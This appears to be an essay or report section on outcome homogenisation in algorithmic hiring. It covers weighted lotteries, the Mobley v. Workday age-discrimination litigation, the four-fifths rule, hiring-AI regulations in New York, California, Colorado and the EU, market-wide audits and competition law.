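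Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether a vendor with only one dataset could produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. They found that the answer depends on why a model fails. If it fails because of a random choice made during training, the vendor can retrain with different random choices. For certain kinds of learning methods, the chance that every model fails the same person then falls rapidly as the vendor adds models.

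Retraining doesn't help if the data lack the necessary information. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background, such as training in a rare trade. A random sample of 1,000 qualified applicants has about a 37 per cent chance of including nobody with that background, and every model trained on that sample may then reject such an applicant. With a sample of 3,000 the chance falls to 5 per cent, and with 5,000 to under 1 per cent. An employer that wants to recognise unusual applicants may therefore need new data more than new models.

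### How a weighted lottery works

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) uses the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness to develop Creel and Hellman's proposal to add some randomness to decisions. Broome thinks that if two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the fair procedure is to draw lots. If one has a slightly stronger claim, he finds it implausible that the other should suddenly have no chance. He therefore favours a lottery that gives people with stronger claims better odds.

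Suppose an employer has two interview places and five applicants, and its software scores each applicant by their estimated chance of passing the interview. In a full weighted lottery, the employer draws one name, with each applicant's chance proportional to their score, then removes that name and draws again. The scores add up to 3, so Amir, who scored 0.9, has a 0.9/3 = 30 per cent chance of winning the first draw. Including the second draw, his chance of an interview is 57 per cent.

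In a partial lottery, the employer gives the strongest applicant a place and draws lots only among those closest to the cut-off. Here Beth and Carla compete for the second place, and Beth's chance is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or 53 per cent.

| Applicant | Score | Interview if the top two get places | Full lottery | Partial lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 0.9 | 100% | 57% | 100% |
| Beth | 0.8 | 100% | 52% | 53% |
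| Carla | 0.7 | 0% | 47% | 47% |
| Dev | 0.4 | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| Ella | 0.2 | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Expected passes | | 1.70 | 1.40 | 1.65 |

The employer loses very little by using the partial lottery, which gives Carla the same chance as the full one. It loses more with the full lottery because it may interview Dev or Ella instead of Amir.

If five employers used this software and all interviewed the top two, Carla would get no interviews. If each held its own partial lottery, she would have about a 4 per cent chance of getting none. The draws must be separate, because a single draw by the vendor would give every employer the same result.

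### When randomness costs little

Jain and colleagues tested lotteries on Swiss unemployment records from 2003. They trained models to predict who would stay out of work for at least a year, as a government might do to decide who should get help finding a job. The models selected the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk. About 63 per cent of those selected did stay unemployed that long, compared with 44 per cent of everyone in the data.

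They then gave half the places to the people with the highest predictions and drew lots for the rest among people on either side of the cut-off. This lowered the 63 per cent figure by only 0.8 percentage points. The models predicted risk weakly and barely distinguished between people near the cut-off, so choosing among those people at random made little difference.

Another method uses model multiplicity to decide who enters the lottery. Jain and colleagues retrained a model 11 times on random halves of the data. Anyone all 11 versions selected got a place, and the others entered a lottery weighted by how many versions had selected them. For one type of model, the lottery allocated about a third of the places, and the success rate fell only from 64.3 to 64.1 per cent. For a less stable type, it allocated almost three quarters of the places, and the rate fell from 62.9 to 61.5 per cent.

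The benefit can be much larger than the loss. In one of Jain and colleagues' simulations with more than two decision-makers, a 2 per cent loss reduced the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by over a fifth. They would not use lotteries everywhere, however. A criminal court must decide whether each defendant is guilty, and defendants are not competing for a limited number of acquittals.

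### A lottery for research grants

Some research funders already hold partial lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses one for its Explorer Grants, which support unusual ideas. Reviewers who don't know the applicants' names decide which proposals are workable and could transform their field. The council then draws lots among the proposals that qualify.

Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed 126 people who had applied between 2013 and 2019. Sixty-three per cent thought a lottery was acceptable for these grants and 25 per cent did not. For other kinds of grant, 40 per cent were in favour and 37 per cent against. People who had won funding were more supportive. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, so it seems to have saved them little work. The survey shows that many researchers will accept a draw among good proposals, but not whether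 the winners produced better or more varied research than the applicants a panel would have chosen.

### Objections to lotteries

Broome's critics object that a lottery may pass over the better candidate. The philosopher Brad Hooker argued that it would be very unfair for someone with a tiny claim to win a weighted lottery against someone with an overwhelming one. Jain and colleagues accept this for extreme cases, such as when a patient with a 1 per cent chance of survival wins a kidney over one with a 99 per cent chance, so they propose partial lotteries.

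Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires a lottery even when the claims are close. They say Broome gives no real argument for his view, and that fairness may require giving the place to the person with the stronger claim. They add that even if the ideal chances for two people were 90 and 10 per cent, choosing the person with the 90 per cent chance for certain would come closer to the ideal than tossing a coin.

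Fishkin can defend a partial lottery without relying on Broome. As with ability tests, he would accept a small loss of accuracy to loosen a bottleneck, and in the example the employer loses only 0.05 expected passes. This reasoning supports giving Carla a chance, but gives little support to a full lottery that might choose Ella over Amir. The argument is weaker for jobs such as surgery, where a small loss of accuracy could do serious harm.

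A lottery also can't add places, so any gain for Carla is a loss for Beth. Fishkin would agree that a lottery is no substitute for more jobs or college places. He also cares whether the same people lose every time, and repeated lotteries make that less likely. But this works only while the losers remain close to the cut-off. In Chambers's story, Oxford could have drawn lots between Jeremy and Jason, but the loser would still have fallen too far behind to enter the later draws.

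Fishkin has no good answer to the complaint that a lottery varies people's luck without rewarding any new kind of merit. If the big test society drew lots among everyone who scored near the pass mark, children would still spend their youth preparing for the test. The lottery would make the test less strict for people near the pass mark, but just as many careers would depend on the test.

A partial lottery might reduce the pressure on some families. If Carla raised her score from 0.7 to 0.81, she would be certain of an interview under the ordinary rule, but in the partial lottery her chance would rise only from 47 to 50 per cent, so her parents would have less reason to pay for a tutor. Dev's parents would have more reason to pay for one, because a score just above Carla's would take him from no chance to an almost even chance. A boy who is good with his hands but bad at tests would gain nothing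 from the draw, and would still need an employer that looks for something other than test scores.

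## Mobley v. Workday and the rules for automated screening

Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the companies. His case has become the main American test of whether a vendor is responsible when many employers use its software and turn down the same person. The court has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

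### A hundred applications

Workday sells personnel software. An applicant who clicks on a job advertisement often lands on the employer's Workday page, where she creates an account and uploads her résumé. Mobley is a black man over forty with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically black college, and has worked in finance, computer support and customer service.

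The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) sets out Mobley's allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage. He says Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there. He also says he applied for a customer service job at Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

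Workday argued that American discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it does not find candidates for employers. But the statutes also cover an employer's "agent", and she held that a vendor can be one if employers delegate to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

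She contrasted this with a spreadsheet, which an employer could use to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over forty without the spreadsheet's maker having any part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools take part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin also imagined a vendor that secretly designs its software to screen out graduates of historically black colleges. Employers who didn't know this would have no intent to discriminate, so if the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

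Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because she found no sign that Workday itself had meant to discriminate. She let Mobley continue with disparate impact claims, which concern a neutral practice's effect on a group. If he had sued the employers separately, he would have needed evidence about each one's hiring. The agent theory lets him challenge the shared parts of their screening in a single case. The spreadsheet example also matters for pluralism, because firms that use the same scoring model judge applicants partly by the same standards, while firms that use the same spreadsheet can still apply different ones.

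The number of rejections also helped Mobley. Lin compared him to 100 qualified applicants with his characteristics who had all been rejected by one employer, and thought his position "even more compelling" because he had been rejected in many industries. This was enough for an early ruling, but the comparison is generous to Mobley, because one man's 100 rejections may all come from a badly written résumé, a problem 100 different applicants would be unlikely to share.

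### The age claim grows

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The employer must also have seen that result, unless Workday rejected the applicant automatically. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

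Workday objected that hundreds of millions of people might join, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. Lin replied that the estimate ignored the limits on who could join, and that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. She also refused to exclude unqualified applicants, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications could still affect whether they receive damages.

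The case widened in July 2025, when Lin refused to exclude applicants screened by HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025). In March 2026, HR Dive reported, she rejected the argument that the federal age law protects only employees, not job applicants, from disparate impact. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on that question.

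In June she had also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable for what it does from its California headquarters, even when the applicant and the job are elsewhere.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

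### Workday's defence

Workday says its customers make the decisions. In its 2025 brief, Workday compares its recruiting software to Microsoft Word, a standard product that each buyer uses as it likes. An employer can switch off the AI features or ignore them, and can read every application itself. The employer can also set the software to reject anyone who answers that they will not relocate, and the rejection may go out immediately. Such a rule involves no AI, and could explain a rejection email sent at two in the morning.

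In the brief, Workday also questions how well the plaintiffs' experiences support the claim. Mobley could document or recall only 20 of his applications. He had applied in industries where he had no experience, and had sometimes left relevant experience off his résumé. The first four people to join him all admitted applying for jobs whose requirements they did not meet, and one of them had got a job at Target through Workday. Mobley alleges in his complaint that pymetrics' games are part of Workday's screening. Workday denies using them and says it only displays scores from outside tests that a customer has chosen.

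According to Bot Mutiny, Workday adds in the November filings that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. In their declarations, the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

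This last point is Workday's strongest, because if people do equally badly where the AI is off, the AI is probably not the reason they are rejected. But most applications fail with or without the AI, so declarations are a poor way to detect a difference. Suppose an applicant has a 5 per cent chance of an offer from employers that don't use the feature and a 2 per cent chance from those that do. If she sends 20 applications to each group, she can expect one offer from the first and 0.4 from the second. She would describe both experiences as almost constant rejection, although the feature had cut her chances by more than half. Only the employers' records could show whether there was a difference.

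Workday also denies that its tools harm anyone unfairly. It said that the tools consider only job qualifications and that it tests them rigorously (quoted in Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). But a tool that doesn't consider age can still have a disparate impact, because a person's listed skills and work history can be related to her age.

### Strict, pervasive or arbitrary

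Judging how strict Workday's screening is requires knowing how often employers interview applicants with each label. A "low" label nearly rules an applicant out if employers interview 20 per cent of applicants with a "strong" match and almost none with a "low" one, but it hardly matters if the rates are 12 and 10 per cent.

How pervasive the screening is depends on how many jobs it covers, not how many employers have Workday. Of the roughly 600 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, fewer than one in five had turned on a disputed feature. If that is typical, an applicant with a "low" match can still apply to most of Workday's customers without the score counting against her. But the employers that use the features may be the largest, and the others may buy similar scores elsewhere.

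Whether the screening is arbitrary depends on how well the scores predict performance. Comparing résumés with job advertisements, though it sounds sensible, might give a low score to a good programmer who describes her skills in outdated terms.

Disparate impact law treats strictness, arbitrariness and pervasiveness differently. Strictness matters indirectly, because plaintiffs must show that the tool caused the disparity, which they can't do if employers ignored its scores. Arbitrariness matters once plaintiffs have shown this, but the federal age law lets a defendant rely on a "reasonable" factor other than age, which is easier to prove than the business necessity that Title VII requires for race and sex. Pervasiveness is not part of the legal test, so a tool that excludes too many older people breaks the same rule whether one firm uses it or 500 do. Pervasiveness does affect how many people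 can join a case, and Lin treated it as a clue that something was wrong.

A victory for Mobley could therefore make Workday's tools fairer to older applicants without making anyone less dependent on them. It might even make screening more uniform, because a vendor liable for its recommendations has a reason to offer every customer one carefully tested model rather than hundreds of different ones.

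### Passing the four-fifths rule

Investigators usually begin with the four-fifths rule, a guideline that American agencies adopted in 1978. They divide a group's selection rate by that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

A ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. At pymetrics, the overall ratio for black applicants was 0.90.

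Suppose 500 older and 500 younger people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer advances 225 of the older applicants and 250 of the younger ones. The pass rates are 45 and 50 per cent, a ratio of 0.9, so every employer satisfies the rule. The table shows how many applicants could still be rejected by all ten employers.

| Employers' decisions | Older people rejected by all ten | Younger people rejected by all ten |
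|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | About 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| Identical | 275 | 250 |
| Identical for older people, unrelated for younger | 275 | Fewer than 1 |

An investigator who checked each employer separately would find a ratio of 0.9 every time. But in the last row, almost every younger person passes at least one employer's screen, compared with 45 per cent of older people, so the ratio across the whole market is about 0.45. Investigators could detect this disparity by applying the four-fifths rule to the whole market. In the middle row, however, the market ratio is still 0.9, and investigators could find those 525 people only by counting the individuals whom every employer rejects.

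Combining employers' figures into one average can hide disparities, and it doesn't track what happens to applicants from one employer to the next. If a tool passes 60 of 100 younger applicants and 40 of 100 older ones for one job, and the reverse for another, the average shows no gap, although the tool fails the rule for both jobs. This is why Bommasani and colleagues examined pymetrics' positions separately. About 31 per cent of black applicants had applied for at least one of the positions with a disparate impact on black people.

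### What the newer rules require

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish the selection rates and impact ratios by sex and race, and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might then face a discrimination suit. The law also does not require figures on age or disability, two of the grounds on which Mobley sued.

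Few employers seem to comply. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. Fines reach $1,500 per violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and has received hardly any. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

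The law applies separately to each employer's use of each tool. Employers that share a tool may pool their data for an audit, but the auditor calculates average rates and does not track individuals, so the published figures cannot show which applicants fail the screening at every employer.

California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated hiring. They cover agents that screen applicants for an employer, and require firms to keep the relevant records for four years. A court may consider whether a firm tested its system for bias, how recently, and what it did about the results, though the regulations do not require an audit. Each case still concerns a particular employer or vendor. The records could help a researcher study a whole market, but each firm keeps its own and nobody has to combine them.

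Colorado went further in 2024 with a law that required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, including those used in hiring. Employers had to assess each system every year and offer rejected applicants an appeal, with human review where feasible. A developer that discovered a risk of discrimination had to warn its known customers and the state's attorney general, so other employers would learn of a fault found at one. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and in 2026 legislators moved to replace its main duties with narrower ones on notice, explanation and human review. An explanation or appeal helps a person with one employer's decision at a time, whereas the original duty to warn applied across a developer's known customers. Neither version would measure how often different systems reject the same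 people.

Connecticut has dealt with a simpler problem. Mills reports that since October 2026, employers there have not been able to defend against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of AI.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its developer must manage risks to people's rights, check the training data for bias, keep technical records, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Employers must tell applicants that they are using the system and assign someone competent to oversee it. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU has moved to delay them until December 2027.

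The Act regulates each product wherever its developer sells it, so it covers more than one employer's hiring. But it does not regulate the combined effect of different products across the market. If five developers' systems all meet the requirements and reject the same people, none of the developers has broken the Act. The EU's planned public register will list high-risk systems and the countries where they are on sale, but not how many employers use each one.

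### Auditing a whole market

An audit of a whole market would follow applicants from one employer to another and measure systemic rejection. Bommasani and colleagues did this for a single vendor, and they recommend that governments create more ways to do independent research. A public body could audit a city's office jobs, for example, if the law required vendors to hand over their scores.

The Workday case shows how hard it is to get the data. Workday's contracts forbid it to look at applicants' confidential details without a court order. Workday says that the data it has produced contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age. Lin had suggested using graduation years to estimate age. But Mobley sometimes left his dates of education off his applications because employers might use them to work out his age, so this method will miss some of the people who most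 fear discrimination. In January 2026 the plaintiffs complained that Workday had delivered evidence late or incomplete, according to an order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026). Researchers who depend on a vendor's goodwill will usually have even more trouble than these plaintiffs, who can ask a court to order disclosure.

Trade secrecy is a smaller obstacle to auditing than it seems, because an auditor need not see how a model works. The same model gives the same applicant the same score each time, so a vendor could run a sample of applicants through all its models on its own computers and release only the results. Pymetrics went further and gave Bommasani and colleagues applicants' game results as well as their scores. The researchers signed agreements to protect the company's confidential information, but the company could not edit or veto their findings.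 An auditor could also send one set of invented résumés through several vendors' systems to see whether the scores agree, though this would not show what employers do with the scores.

Following real people across vendors raises a harder privacy problem. Someone would have to link each person's applications, which would produce a list of people every employer had rejected. If employers got hold of it, they could use it as a blacklist. A public body would have to keep the names separate from the scores and publish only totals.

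The audit would also not show how much overlap is too much. Employers looking for nurses should all reject people without nursing qualifications. To tell whether the other shared rejections were mistakes, the auditor would need to know how the rejected people would have performed, and nobody has that information because nobody hired them. Employers could collect some of it by interviewing a few randomly chosen low-scoring applicants and hiring those who did well. Market-wide audits are therefore better suited to finding severe bottlenecks than to proving that they are arbitrary.

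### Competition law

Creel and Hellman want to stop one company's algorithms from dominating hiring. This might seem a natural job for competition authorities, which already study whole markets and can block mergers. Hiring vendors have been buying one another. Workday bought HiredScore, and another firm bought pymetrics in 2022.

American merger law forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Employers are the customers in this market, so an authority would normally consider whether they will pay more or get worse software. A vendor does not break the law by winning most of the market with a cheaper and more accurate product, even if the people who get low scores from it have nowhere else to apply.

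Antitrust law could also apply to agreements between employers. Ten firms that agreed to reject everyone on a shared list could be sued for organising a boycott, but firms that separately decide to buy the same score have made no such agreement. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords used it to share private data and avoid competing on price. A similar case might succeed against employers that used common software to hold down wages. A case over screening would be harder to bring, because employers that share a ranking tend to compete more fiercely for the people at the top.

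Merger control could still preserve some variety, especially if a vendor planned to buy a rival and move all customers onto one model. An authority could require the vendor to keep both products available. But the number of vendors is a poor guide to how many different judgements applicants face. One vendor may train separate models on different data, as Workday says it does for its three features, while rival vendors may build on the same language model. Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies share many of their errors. Blocking a merger between rivals with similar models could therefore leave applicants with almost the same scores as allowing it would.
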